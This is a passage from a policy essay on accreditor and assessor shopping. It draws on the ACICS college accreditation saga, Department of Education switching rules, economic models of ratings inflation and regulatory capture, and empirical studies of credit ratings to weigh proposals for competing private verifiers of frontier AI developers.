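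Two of Delta's brands had started closing campuses when Ancora Education planned to buy 19 Delta campuses and run them as branches of Platt College, according to the Center for American Progress' *A Second Status Update on ACICS Colleges*. ACCSC already accredited Platt, and two Delta brands were soon reporting ACCSC accreditation on their websites. The sale would give the campuses the access to aid that ACCET had denied them. The campuses would have to meet ACCSC's benchmarks as branches, and a new owner might run them better, so the sale was more than a way around ACCET's refusal. But it shows that a refusal may have little effect if a college with a different accreditor can buy the refused campuses.

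### Did colleges migrate to lenient accreditors?

Derecognition forced these colleges to move, so the move itself is not evidence of their motives. Where they applied is better evidence, but much of the pattern can be explained by the kinds of colleges each agency accredits. ABHES specialises in health education, so a college that trains medical assistants might apply there whatever its quality. ACCSC mainly accredits for-profit career colleges, and most ACICS members were for-profit. Any colleges that applied to ACCET in search of leniency misjudged it.

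ABHES approved 31 of its 34 applicants, which could mean that it was lenient or that its applicants were good. One reason to suspect leniency is that by 2017 its applicants included National College and Spencerian College, both of which Kentucky's attorney general had sued over their job placement claims, though neither admitted wrongdoing. We can't tell which explanation is right without a re-check of the approved colleges.

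Selection by the stricter accreditors also affected which colleges stayed with ACICS. ACCSC approved only about half of the colleges that applied to it, and ACCET approved hardly any. When Secretary DeVos restored ACICS, it kept many of the colleges that the others had not accepted. Robinson and Klebs report that, between the two terminations, only 30% of students at ACICS colleges earned more than the average high school graduate. This poor result may be partly because other accreditors had already taken ACICS's better colleges. Such selection would have left ACICS with weaker colleges even if no college had looked for a lenient accreditor.

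Colleges most often moved to ACCSC, which had tougher written standards than ACICS in 2011, so the typical move was to an accreditor that was stricter on paper. The claim that colleges "migrated to lenient accreditors" is defensible only if it means that some of the new accreditors still approved colleges with very poor results.

### Colleges that chose ACICS before 2016

The moves into ACICS are a better test of accreditor shopping because colleges made them voluntarily, but there is little evidence about them. Westwood College's move in 2011 is the clearest case, though the account of its motive comes from the accreditor it left.

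The other case concerns campuses that Kaplan, a large education company, ran before they became part of Brightwood. The Center for American Progress reports that many of them switched to ACICS after ACCSC and the Council on Occupational Education sanctioned them for failing student outcome requirements. The order of events suggests that they switched to escape the sanctions, but the Center doesn't give dates, the number of campuses or any explanation from the company. When ACICS lost recognition, Brightwood had to apply to ACCET and again had problems with student outcomes.

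Neither case shows how many colleges joined ACICS from other accreditors, or how many of those were under sanction at the time, so it is unclear whether shopping was common or Westwood and the Kaplan campuses were exceptions. Colleges have switched accreditors too rarely for statistics to settle the question, and the U.S. Department of Education blames earlier regulations for how few have switched.

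### The rules on switching

Administrations have differed widely in what they accept as "reasonable cause" for changing accreditor. The Higher Education Act sets a similar test for a college that wants two institutional accreditors at once, and the college must say which one its federal aid depends on.

Under the regulation that applies until July 2027, a college normally cannot switch accreditor if in the past two years an accreditor has withdrawn its accreditation, put it on probation, suspended it or ordered it to show cause why it should stay accredited (Penn Hill Group, *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)*, 2026). The Secretary can make an exception if the accreditor denied the college due process, applied its standards inconsistently or failed to respect the college's mission. A marked-up draft from the Department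 of Education (2026) includes a further exception, for a withdrawal that the same accreditor later rescinded.

Florida's law makes public colleges switch accreditor at every renewal, which its supporters said would bring "fresh perspectives". It also lets colleges sue an accreditor over "retaliatory action", which it does not define. The Biden administration responded in 2022 with guidance against accreditor shopping. According to New America's *Not so fast! Department of Education Puts Colleges on Notice* (2022), the guidance required colleges to get the Department of Education's permission before applying to a new accreditor, explain their reasons, and send a full record of their dealings with the old one. The Department also wanted evidence that the college had chosen its new accreditor freely, because federal law requires membership of an accreditor to be voluntary. New America thought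 this could leave Florida's public colleges unable to obey both state and federal law.

The Trump administration revoked those rules in new guidance on 1 May 2025. The Department now treats a complete application as approved if it does not act within 30 days, unless the regulations prohibit the change. The reasons it accepts include state laws like Florida's, a better fit with a college's religious mission, and an accreditor's insistence on diversity policies that the Department considers discriminatory, as Inside Higher Ed reported. The Middle States Commission on Higher Education, an accreditor with several colleges stuck in the old process, welcomed the change and said the remaining restrictions would stop colleges from escaping accountability.

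New America was much more critical. It objected that a college need only send a checklist and its latest proof of renewal, which may be nearly ten years old and not show whether the college is now under investigation. It also cited a former employee's account that the office handling these applications had shrunk from more than 190 staff to fewer than 30. If that is accurate, the 30-day limit could run out on many applications before staff review them.

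New America also complained that a college on probation could now switch accreditors by claiming that its accreditor had not respected the college's mission. The regulation already contained that exception, but the guidance made it less likely that anyone would check the claim.

The 2026 rule replaces the two-year bar with a presumption that the college has reasonable cause to change accreditor. The test now depends on why the college wants to leave, rather than on what its accreditor recently did to it. This comes closer to the real problem, because shopping is a matter of motive. But the Department will have to prove motive, which is hard, whereas anyone can look up a probation order.

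The change may matter even more for colleges that want two accreditors. Under the new rule, probation or even the loss of accreditation will not by itself make it unreasonable to seek a second accreditor. The Secretary could still refuse if the college was trying to avoid oversight. But a college on probation that adds a second accreditor in case it loses the first would closely resemble the for-profit colleges that led Congress to create the test in 1992.

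Penn Hill Group reads the proposed rule as ending the requirement for prior approval, but the text is less clear. A college would still have to submit its materials and show cause before the Secretary recognises its new accreditation, so the Department would keep the power to refuse. The college would also have to announce the change on its website within ten business days and make reasonable efforts to tell current students and recent graduates.

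A committee that included colleges, students, state officials and accreditors agreed on the text in May 2026. An ACCSC representative held the seat for institutional accreditors. Agreement required only that no member dissent. The Department published the proposal in August, received more than 7,000 comments and released the final rule on 29 October. Until the rule takes effect, colleges remain under the older regulation and the 2025 guidance.

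*College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states plan to switch to a new accreditor backed by Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. These universities have little in common with the chains that ACICS approved, and nothing suggests that they are switching to avoid completion or placement benchmarks. Their moves could finally give researchers a sizeable group of voluntary switches to study, although state governments, not the universities, may be making the choice.

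### Would more competition help?

When the Department released the final rule, Under Secretary Nicholas Kent said that accreditors had "effectively served as a cartel", Blake reported. The Department bases its case on the limited competition among accreditors, which have rarely tried to recruit one another's colleges. Switching is expensive and puts federal aid at risk, so colleges stay with their accreditors, which then have little reason to cut costs or try new methods. The Department expects competition to make accreditation cheaper and more responsive, and to encourage accreditors to develop better measures of student success.

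The Department of Education has tried to bring in new accreditors as well as loosen the rules on switching. In a February 2026 interpretive rule, it called the requirement for two years of prior accrediting work a primary obstacle to new entrants. Under the new rule, an accreditor can apply for recognition once it has a single applicant, but it must have accredited at least one college or programme before the department grants recognition. It will lose recognition if no client relies on it for access to federal programmes within two years. The department has also awarded nearly $15 million to support emerging accreditors and help colleges gain or change accreditation.

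The Department's evidence comes mostly from other markets, including research on innovation and a theoretical model of certifiers. The Department also cites a study in which restaurants improved after their hygiene grades were displayed. Public inspectors issued those grades, and restaurants could not choose their inspector. The study therefore supports giving consumers better information, but provides little evidence on letting clients choose who assesses them.

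The ACICS record is more relevant to the Department's claim that competition makes it easier to withdraw recognition from a bad accreditor. By the deadline, 111 of ACICS's colleges had found another accreditor, but 85 had not, and the for-profit colleges' trade association had spent the winter pressing Congress for more time. Having more accreditors helps colleges that a competent accreditor would accept. The worst colleges are the hardest to place, and new accreditors would help them only by being more lenient.

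ACICS also gives reason to doubt that federal minimum requirements can prevent a race to the bottom, since the Department found it fully compliant a year before Corinthian collapsed.

*Title IV Accreditation* (2026), a paper by Veterans Education Success, a nonprofit that advises veterans on education benefits, is as critical of accreditors as the Department is. It argues that colleges have captured them through dues and seats on their boards. But it disagrees with the Department about the remedy. Every recognised accreditor gives access to the same federal aid, and the paper argues that none brings more prestige than another, so an accreditor can win clients only by asking less of them. The paper makes an exception for accreditors of individual programmes, such as nursing or engineering. Colleges can receive federal aid without this approval, so they pay for it mainly when it improves their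 reputation, and approval from a lenient accreditor improves it less.

Its main example is banking. Before 2011, US banks could choose among federal supervisors funded by fees from the banks they supervised. In 2003 the head of one of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision, posed with a chainsaw over a stack of regulations. Countrywide Financial, then the largest US mortgage lender, moved to that office in 2007, reportedly because it was the most lenient supervisor, and collapsed within a year. Congress later abolished the office. This is a good example of a client shopping for a supervisor, but weaker evidence that lenient supervision caused the failures. The office oversaw institutions that specialised in home loans, and a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor.

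Veterans Education Success goes too far when it predicts that any college will be able to find an accreditor if the number of accreditors grows. ACCET refused large chains even though their fees would have been valuable. It may have cared about its reputation, or it may have been cautious because ACICS had just lost recognition. If caution was the reason, competition is less dangerous when accreditors believe that the Department will act against them. Veterans Education Success itself accepts that there could be both more accreditors and better oversight if the Department greatly strengthened its recognition criteria. It disagrees with the Department largely about whether the present criteria are strong enough.

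A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the Higher Education Accreditation Accountability Act, would restore some of the barriers. It would require new accreditors to have accredited at least one college or programme for two years and to show that they can enforce their standards. According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office, the Department would also have to invite public comment on each application to switch and investigate whether the college was trying to avoid scrutiny. A college could not show reasonable cause for switching if its current accreditor had disciplined it in certain ways. Schiff's office also says that unnamed former officials of defunct accreditors lobbied the incoming administration for easier entry and are preparing to found new agencies.

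The bill would make it harder for a college to leave an accreditor that had just punished it. It would do less to stop a college in good standing from switching to get an easier review, and accreditors would still depend on their members' fees.

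## What economic theory predicts when clients choose their assessor

Few colleges have changed accreditor by choice, so their records can't show how much harm shopping does. Economic models can at least show when to expect harm and what it depends on. In the simplest case, shopping misleads relying parties even though every provider is honest.

### Shopping among honest assessors

Suppose that assessors measure a client's quality with a normally distributed random error, and that the client's true quality is one standard deviation of that error below the pass mark. An honest assessor will pass this client only if the error raises its score by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. If the client tries three assessors whose errors are independent and shows only the best verdict, it fails only when all three fail it. The chance of that is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about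 60%, so the client passes 40% of the time. With five assessors, it passes 58% of the time.

| Client's true quality | One assessor | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the mark | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| At the mark | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| One below | 16% | 40% | 58% |
| Two below | 2% | 7% | 11% |

Clients close to the pass threshold gain most from this kind of shopping, while those far below it gain little. If a client far below the threshold passes, the more likely explanation is that its provider was lenient or used a method that missed the problem.

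Shopping also makes a pass less informative. If half of all clients are one standard deviation above the pass mark and half are one below, 16% of those that pass a single assessor should have failed. That share rises to 29% when every client shows the best of three verdicts, and to 37% with the best of five.

The extra assessments do this damage only because the client hides the unfavorable results. If relying parties saw all three results and averaged them, the errors would partly cancel, and a client one standard deviation below the mark would pass only 4% of the time. Three assessments can therefore make a verdict much more or much less reliable than one would, depending on who decides what to publish.

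A regulator that can't see the hidden verdicts could raise the pass mark. The mark would have to rise by about 0.6 standard deviations to bring the weak client's chance of passing within three tries back to 16%. But a good client that went to only one assessor would then pass 66% of the time instead of 84%, so it would have a reason to start shopping too.

How much a client gains from shopping around also depends on how far assessors disagree. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, perhaps because they use the same methods, the weak client's chance of passing at least one of three assessments is 32% instead of 40%. If better methods instead halve the error, the same client is two standard deviations below the pass mark, and its chance is 7%.

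Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, used this dependence on disagreement to explain inflated credit ratings. A credit rating agency judges how likely a bond or similar product is to default, usually for a fee from the issuer selling it. In their model, each agency's forecast is unbiased, but the issuer can look at several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before auctioning the product. Agencies give similar ratings to simple products, so issuers gain little from shopping. Once products are complex enough, ratings differ enough to make shopping worthwhile.

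Skreta and Veldkamp's theory tries to explain why credit ratings became too generous when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet until shortly before the financial crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades. The conflict of interest this created could not by itself explain the timing. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the growing complexity of the rated assets had triggered ratings shopping. If they are right, assessments can become less reliable even when no one in the market has become less honest.

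### When leniency pays

Providers may also misreport their findings to win business. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies that can do this. Half of the products they rate are good and never default, and the others default with some fixed probability. An agency posts its fee, studies a product and proposes a rating of good or bad. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so no issuer buys a bad one. Investors can't see what the agency found. But if a product with a good rating defaults, they learn whether the agency knew it was bad, and if so they ignore its ratings from then on.

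A rating agency that finds a product is bad can tell the truth and earn nothing, or call it good and collect the fee. Investors catch the lie only if the agency's finding was correct and the product then defaults. If findings are correct 90% of the time and bad products default 10% of the time, the chance of exposure is 9%. The agency will inflate the rating if the fee is more than 9% of the value of the future profits it would lose if caught.

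The same condition applies to any assurance provider that cares only about money. Leniency pays when

fee at stake > chance of exposure × value of lost reputation.

A provider that would keep a $2 million fee by being lenient, but lose $30 million in future business if exposed, breaks even when the chance of exposure is about 6.7%. Leniency is profitable at 5%, where the expected loss is $1.5 million, but not at 10%, where it is $3 million. This calculation leaves out the many people who would refuse to sell a verdict at any price, though they may get less of the work over time if lenient providers win more clients.

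The fee at stake includes everything the provider would lose if the client left, which can be far more than one year's contract. If exposure would destroy the whole business, the break-even chance of exposure equals the client's share of that business, which is one fifteenth in the example. A provider with fifty equal clients gains from leniency only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. With five clients the threshold is 20%, and with two it is 50%. A provider whose only client will leave over a bad verdict always does better by being lenient, unless exposure causes losses beyond the business itself, such as damages.

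Penalties of that kind would have to be large. Suppose the provider with five clients has future business worth $30 million, or $6 million per client, and the chance of exposure is 5%. Exposure would have to cost the provider $120 million before honesty paid, so it would need to face $90 million in damages or fines on top of losing its $30 million in business.

Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies in their model are more inclined to inflate ratings for large and repeat issuers. They cite a Securities and Exchange Commission finding that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An agency that displeased one of them could lose a lot of work.

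### Why more competition may not help

In a two-period version of the model, Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate their ratings under exactly the same condition whether there is one agency or two, although economists usually expect competition to discipline sellers. Competition has two effects, which cancel. It reduces the temptation to lie, because a second good rating adds less to a product's price than the first, so two rival agencies can each charge less than a monopolist. But it also reduces the value of an agency's reputation, which depends only on what the agency can charge in future.

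Competition lets issuers shop for ratings. When two honest agencies disagree, the issuer publishes the good rating, discards the bad one, and sets a price that only investors who take the rating at face value will pay. An honest monopoly therefore serves the market better than two honest rivals, even though two ratings contain more information than one. However, two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. In a 2007 model, the same economists had also found that competition makes banks less inclined to oversell their own products to customers who rely on the banks' advice. Competition causes problems for ratings because the client can collect several verdicts and choose which to use.

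The gain from shopping also depends on the investors. If all of them understood the agencies' incentives, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would gain nothing by shopping. The model therefore includes "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value. Investors can do this without being foolish, for example if they are fund managers whose pay hardly depends on whether an investment turns out well, or whose rules allow them to buy only highly rated products.

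A law can thus make relying parties act like trusting investors. The Department of Education pays out the same federal aid on any recognised accreditor's approval, even if its staff know which accreditors are lenient. A law that accepts a certificate from any licensed AI verifier would have the same effect on courts and regulators. This is a stronger reason to worry about giving certificates legal weight than public gullibility is, because better public information would not change what officials must accept by law.

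According to Bolton and colleagues, rating agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings in a boom. More investors are trusting then, which makes the fees more attractive, and fewer products default, which lowers the chance of exposure.

In a further version of the model, issuers can also change what they submit. An issuer with a bad rating splits the product into a safer and a riskier part, keeps the riskier part, and makes the safer one just safe enough to earn a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that this reduces total welfare, because the only purpose of the split is to attract trusting investors. An AI developer that limits an audit's scope does something similar, but without making anything safer.

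The model can also be used to test remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model this removes the reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop because they can choose not to publish a bad rating. Requiring them to disclose every rating they have paid for would prevent this. Together, the two rules give the best result possible with the information the agencies have.

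Upfront fees also create a new problem, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work. If accuracy is expensive and outsiders can't verify it, the agency will choose methods no more accurate than a coin toss, and issuers will stop hiring it. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to oversee methods as well. They also warn that issuers may sound out agencies informally before any formal rating exists. A developer could likewise ask several evaluators informally what they would expect to find.

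### Capture as a side deal

Shopping models treat the provider as a seller, but another line of theory treats it as a supervisor who can make a secret deal with the party it watches. Jean Tirole modelled such deals in 1986, in a hierarchy where a principal relies on a supervisor to observe the agent who does the work. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to regulation, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor and a monopoly firm as the agent.

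The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't. A low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one, receive a generous price and keep the difference. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs, which it can show to Congress or hide but can't forge. If the proof shows low costs, the firm gains when the agency hides it, and will pay the agency up to the amount of that gain.

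Secret payments are inefficient, because they risk punishment and often take roundabout forms. So giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the firm more than $1. Congress can defeat the deal if it pays the agency a reward for revealing the proof that is at least

firm's gain from concealment ÷ firm's cost of giving the agency $1 of benefit.

If concealment is worth $10 million to the firm and each dollar of benefit it gives the agency costs it $2, the firm can offer at most $5 million of benefit. A reward of $5 million is then enough to match that offer. If the firm finds a way to deliver the benefit for $1.25 per dollar, the reward must rise to $8 million.

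Assurance providers usually receive no such reward. A flat fee pays the same for a damaging finding as for a clean report. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the reward for honesty is then zero, so any inducement from the client gives the provider a financial reason to hide a damaging finding. The provider still has other reasons to be honest, such as its reputation.

Laffont and Tirole list several inducements that are more common than bribes. Officials may hope for a job with the firm or its lawyers, or get on well with the people they regulate. A firm can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or work through politicians who have influence over it. These inducements can work even when the client doesn't pay the supervisor's fee. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm can capture the agency even though the agency's income comes from Congress.

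A developer may give up very little by granting early access to a new model, and that access may be worth a great deal to an evaluator whose research depends on it. Laffont and Tirole assume instead that a benefit always costs the firm more than it is worth to the agency. If that assumption fails here, a reward for honest reporting would have to be larger than the developer's whole gain from concealment, which could be enormous for a company about to release its main product.

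The other remedy is to reduce what the client stands to gain. In the model, Congress does this by giving a firm that reports high costs less reason to cut them, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to pose as a high-cost firm. But firms that really do have high costs then make less effort to reduce them, and consumers pay more. The equivalent in college accreditation would be to replace all-or-nothing federal aid with graduated consequences. Colleges would then have less reason to pressure their accreditors, but also less reason to improve.

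Under the best policy in this model, no bribes occur. The harm comes from the rules that guard against bribery, which reward the agency and weaken the firm's incentives. A lack of corruption cases is therefore poor evidence that capture does little harm.

Relying parties also can't easily outbid the client. In this model, a group has influence over the agency only when it gains from hidden information. Consumers want the truth to come out, so they have no reason to pay for silence, and a counter-bribe for honesty would give the agency no incentive it didn't already have. Two groups that both benefit from secrecy make matters worse together, even if they are otherwise opponents.

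Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that they oversimplify by assuming that Congress wants what is best for everyone. The assumption matters because a reward for damaging findings works only if the body that pays it wants to hear them, as the Department of Education's reversals over ACICS show. The model also depends on evidence that nobody can forge. A bounty on safety failures could tempt an evaluator to report doubtful ones, and if other experts could not tell whether a finding was real, the bounty would replace a bias toward the client with a bias toward finding fault.

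### The case for regulatory markets

A growing number of scholars and policymakers want government-supervised private bodies to compete to oversee AI developers. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the objectives and licenses private regulators that compete over how best to meet them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces Fathom's model legislation to Ball's proposal.

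The argument starts from the premise that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that a rule written today may be useless after the next advance. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes Hadfield and Clark's main concern as the need for regulation that can adapt to AI's pervasive influence. Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the required outcomes and leave the methods to specialists, who could revise them without waiting for a new law.

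Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues for competition among such verifiers in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license them. He expects an open market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Each verifier would build a track record, and developers would avoid any that were slow, incompetent or overpriced. Verifiers that did biased or shoddy work would lose their licences.

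Supporters also have a good answer to the ratings model. Bolton and colleagues assume that only investors punish a dishonest agency, and only after a default, but a licensing body could inspect a verifier's work at any time and shut the verifier down. The ratings market was also heavily protected from new competitors. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave seven agencies a special status that many laws came to rely on, mergers reduced them to three, and for years the Commission admitted hardly any others. A market that let new verifiers in and removed dishonest ones might behave quite differently. The alternative to private verifiers is a government agency that knows less and that developers could capture through all the channels Laffont and Tirole describe.

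This argument is serious, but it depends on several conditions holding at once. First, government must be able to state the outcome it wants with little room for interpretation. As King describes it, the test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a developer's practices achieve "acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk". If each verifier decides what is acceptable, verifiers will compete on the standard as well as the method, and a developer can choose the verifier whose standard it prefers.

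Developers must also want rigour, or at least gain from it. King is right that they will avoid slow and incompetent verifiers, but a slow verifier may simply be thorough. A developer that needs a licence to operate wants a fast, cheap and favourable verdict that is competent enough for the licensing body to accept. It will pay for more rigour only if its customers, insurers or investors can recognise and reward it. Otherwise, other developers will mostly learn from a verifier's track record how pleasant it is to work with.

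The licensing body must then notice bad work and act on it. The threat of losing a licence raises the penalty for bad work that is exposed, without making exposure more likely. The Department of Education already had the power to remove accreditors, and it took eleven years to remove ACICS permanently. If government lacks the expertise to set technical rules, it may also lack the expertise to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Supporters can fairly reply that checking someone else's work is easier than doing it. That is often true of calculations, but less often of searches for hidden dangers, which the checker may have to repeat.

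The licensing body must also be able to remove a verifier without causing too much disruption. Dozens of ACICS's colleges still had no other accreditor at the 2018 deadline. If one of three AI verifiers lost its licence, the other two might not have enough staff to take on its clients, and the government would then have to either let developers continue without a valid assessment or stop them from releasing models. A verifier that knows this has less to fear from the licensing body.

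Ball's comparison with banking is useful because banks, too, have expert supervisors with strong legal powers. But Countrywide's move to the Office of Thrift Supervision suggests that expertise and legal powers do not prevent shopping.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Frontier AI systems are at least as hard to assess as the products that Skreta and Veldkamp had in mind. Without agreed criteria, honest evaluators are likely to disagree often, which makes shopping worthwhile. Regulatory markets would probably widen the disagreement, because verifiers competing on methods would measure different things in different ways. A licensing body could impose common tests, as King suggests when proposing that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation supply shared methods. Common tests would reduce the scope for shopping, but they would also limit the experimentation that is supposed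 to justify the market and make all verifiers tend to miss the same dangers.

As King describes it, the FRONTIER Act would require a full assessment only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the previous three years. Very few companies could meet both thresholds, perhaps fewer than the dozen arrangers that dominated the market for subprime ratings. If five developers split their business equally among three verifiers, each verifier would depend on one or two clients for all its revenue. By the condition above, leniency would then be profitable unless the chance of exposure was at least 50%. Verifiers could reduce this dependence by also working for smaller AI companies or for government, and requiring them to do so would probably help more than a general rule on independence.

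Scarce expertise could make verifiers either stronger or weaker. If developers need more assessments than the available experts can carry out, a verifier that loses a client can quickly find another, so it risks little income by being strict. This works only when clients are queuing, which seems unlikely with so few buyers. Scarcity also makes each expert more valuable to developers, who can offer the future jobs that Laffont and Tirole describe. And it makes a verifier's licence harder to withdraw, because few others could replace it.

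The biggest difficulty may be the rarity of failures that would expose a lenient verifier. Credit ratings are tested regularly, because bonds default and investors notice. AI systems also fail visibly, but the laws that would create regulatory markets mainly concern catastrophes, which may never happen even if a verifier has been lenient for years. If a wrongly approved model has a 1% chance of causing an incident that exposes its verifier, a $2 million fee outweighs the expected loss of any reputation worth less than $200 million. A lenient verifier can also claim it made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell leniency from honest mistakes after a default, and call this assumption "somewhat extreme".

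Re-checks could expose leniency before a disaster does. If an independent assessor re-examined one verdict in ten at random and detected leniency four times out of five, a lenient verdict would have an 8% chance of being exposed, enough to deter the provider with a $2 million fee and a $30 million reputation. Deterring a verifier with five equal clients would require re-checking more than one verdict in four. With two equal clients, it would require re-checking more than three in five. The fewer clients each verifier has, the larger the share of assessments the government would have to repeat.

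AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer at a low premium has to pay for the damage the developer causes, even if nobody can prove that the insurer was lenient. This is an advantage over a verifier that risks only its reputation. Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but an insurer with $1 billion of capital and no other backing expects to lose only $1 million a year, and would make money on any premium above that. Pricing the risk would also be hard. Tomei and colleagues, who favour insurance, note that the opacity of AI systems makes their weaknesses difficult to assess, and that many companies build on the same few models,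 so one fault could produce claims across several industries at once.

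## What records from ratings, vehicle inspection and financial audits show

Credit rating agencies, car inspection stations, company auditors and factory auditors issue enough verdicts for researchers to test the theory against records. In each of these markets, the client often chooses or pays its assessor. Researchers seldom know what the correct verdict was, so they mostly compare verdicts on similar clients under different conditions, such as stronger or weaker competition among assessors.

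### Corporate bonds after Fitch expanded

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated US corporate bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge them. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most kinds of transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to examine how Moody's and S&P behaved as Fitch became a stronger rival. It controls for companies' characteristics, lasting differences between industries and trends common to all industries.

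As Fitch gained share, the other two agencies' ratings moved closer to AAA, the top grade, and explained less of the variation in bond yields. Ratings also became a worse guide to default. Companies rated speculative grade, the riskier of the two broad categories, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Both figures come from one version of the analysis and cover only S&P's ratings, but a fall of that size would matter to investors who rely on ratings.

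Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did, so issuers were not abandoning the older agencies for Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think a more likely explanation is that a third competitor reduced the future profits that a good reputation could bring. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a smaller temptation to inflate ratings exactly offsets this loss. If Becker and Milbourn are right, it did not fully offset the loss in practice.

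Fitch may, however, have expanded in industries where the quality of ratings was about to fall anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked for this and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profits, and that accounting ratios predicted default as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere. Their results also held when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its position in 1995.

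In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also measured competition by Fitch's share, but found no relation between that share and the level of ratings after correcting for unobserved industry effects. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for lasting differences between industries, so the disagreement is probably about conditions that change over time. Whether competition inflated corporate ratings therefore remains unsettled. The finding about default is separate, because ratings can become less informative without becoming higher on average.

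The evidence from government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, so S&P and Moody's were not simply matching whichever rival was gaining share. Tighter regulation of the agencies also weakened their tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

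Competition has helped in some markets. *Reputation and competition*, an early draft by Becker and Milbourn (2009), cites research showing that insurance company ratings became more informative after S&P entered the market and ended A.M. Best's monopoly. It also cites evidence that competition improved the work of equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and usually learn within a year whether they were right. By contrast, a corporate bond's rating is paid for by the issuer, and the bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

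### Complex securities before 2008

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. Holders of the safest slice are paid first, so most of a pool of risky debt can carry an AAA rating. Bankers wanted the AAA slice to be as large as possible.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested two explanations for the generous ratings of CDOs before the financial crisis. If agencies kept to their standards and issuers shopped among them, a slice with two AAA ratings should have been safer than a slice with one, because it had met both agencies' standards. If agencies bent their standards to keep business, which Griffin and colleagues call catering, a second AAA rating would not indicate that a slice was safer.

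Across 2,790 CDOs, investors accepted lower yields on AAA slices that both Moody's and S&P had rated, but these slices defaulted more often than AAA slices that only one of them had rated. Issuers obtained ratings from both agencies for about 85% of the capital that either rated AAA, and the two agencies nearly always agreed on that rating.

The agencies agreed despite large differences in their assumptions. For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues obtained the detailed assumptions behind both ratings. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of the correlation between defaults differed by 57%. In the same model, these differences changed the size of the AAA slice by about 10%.

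The rating agencies narrowed the gap by adjusting their own models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P added about 7% to its own figure. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying debt were 10% more generous than Moody's, Moody's added 3.5% to its own figure.

This could happen without the agencies talking to each other. A banker could tell one agency what the other was likely to say, and could pay a small fee to break a contract and keep an unwanted rating secret. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one questionable deal. The banker took that deal to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

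Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades later, which suggests that analysts weren't adjusting for something they knew and the model left out, since deals adjusted for that reason should have performed well. When one agency had originally judged the underlying debt to be riskier than the other had, it also later downgraded the deal further. These findings are good evidence of catering, although they show an association between one agency's leniency and the other's adjustments, not why analysts made them. Griffin and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work on other asset-backed securities supported the shopping explanation, because securities with a single rating were downgraded more. The data in that work ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

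In the model by Bolton and colleagues, making issuers disclose every rating they paid for would stop ratings shopping. Such disclosure would have revealed little about most of these deals, because investors could already see two ratings, both AAA. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their assumptions, their fees and every discretionary adjustment, which would have told investors more.

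### Why garages pass dirty cars

Most Californian drivers needed a certificate every two years showing that their car met emission limits, and they could choose which private garage tested it. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that customers could generally give inspectors a reason to help them pass, even though a garage that failed a car could often sell the repair.

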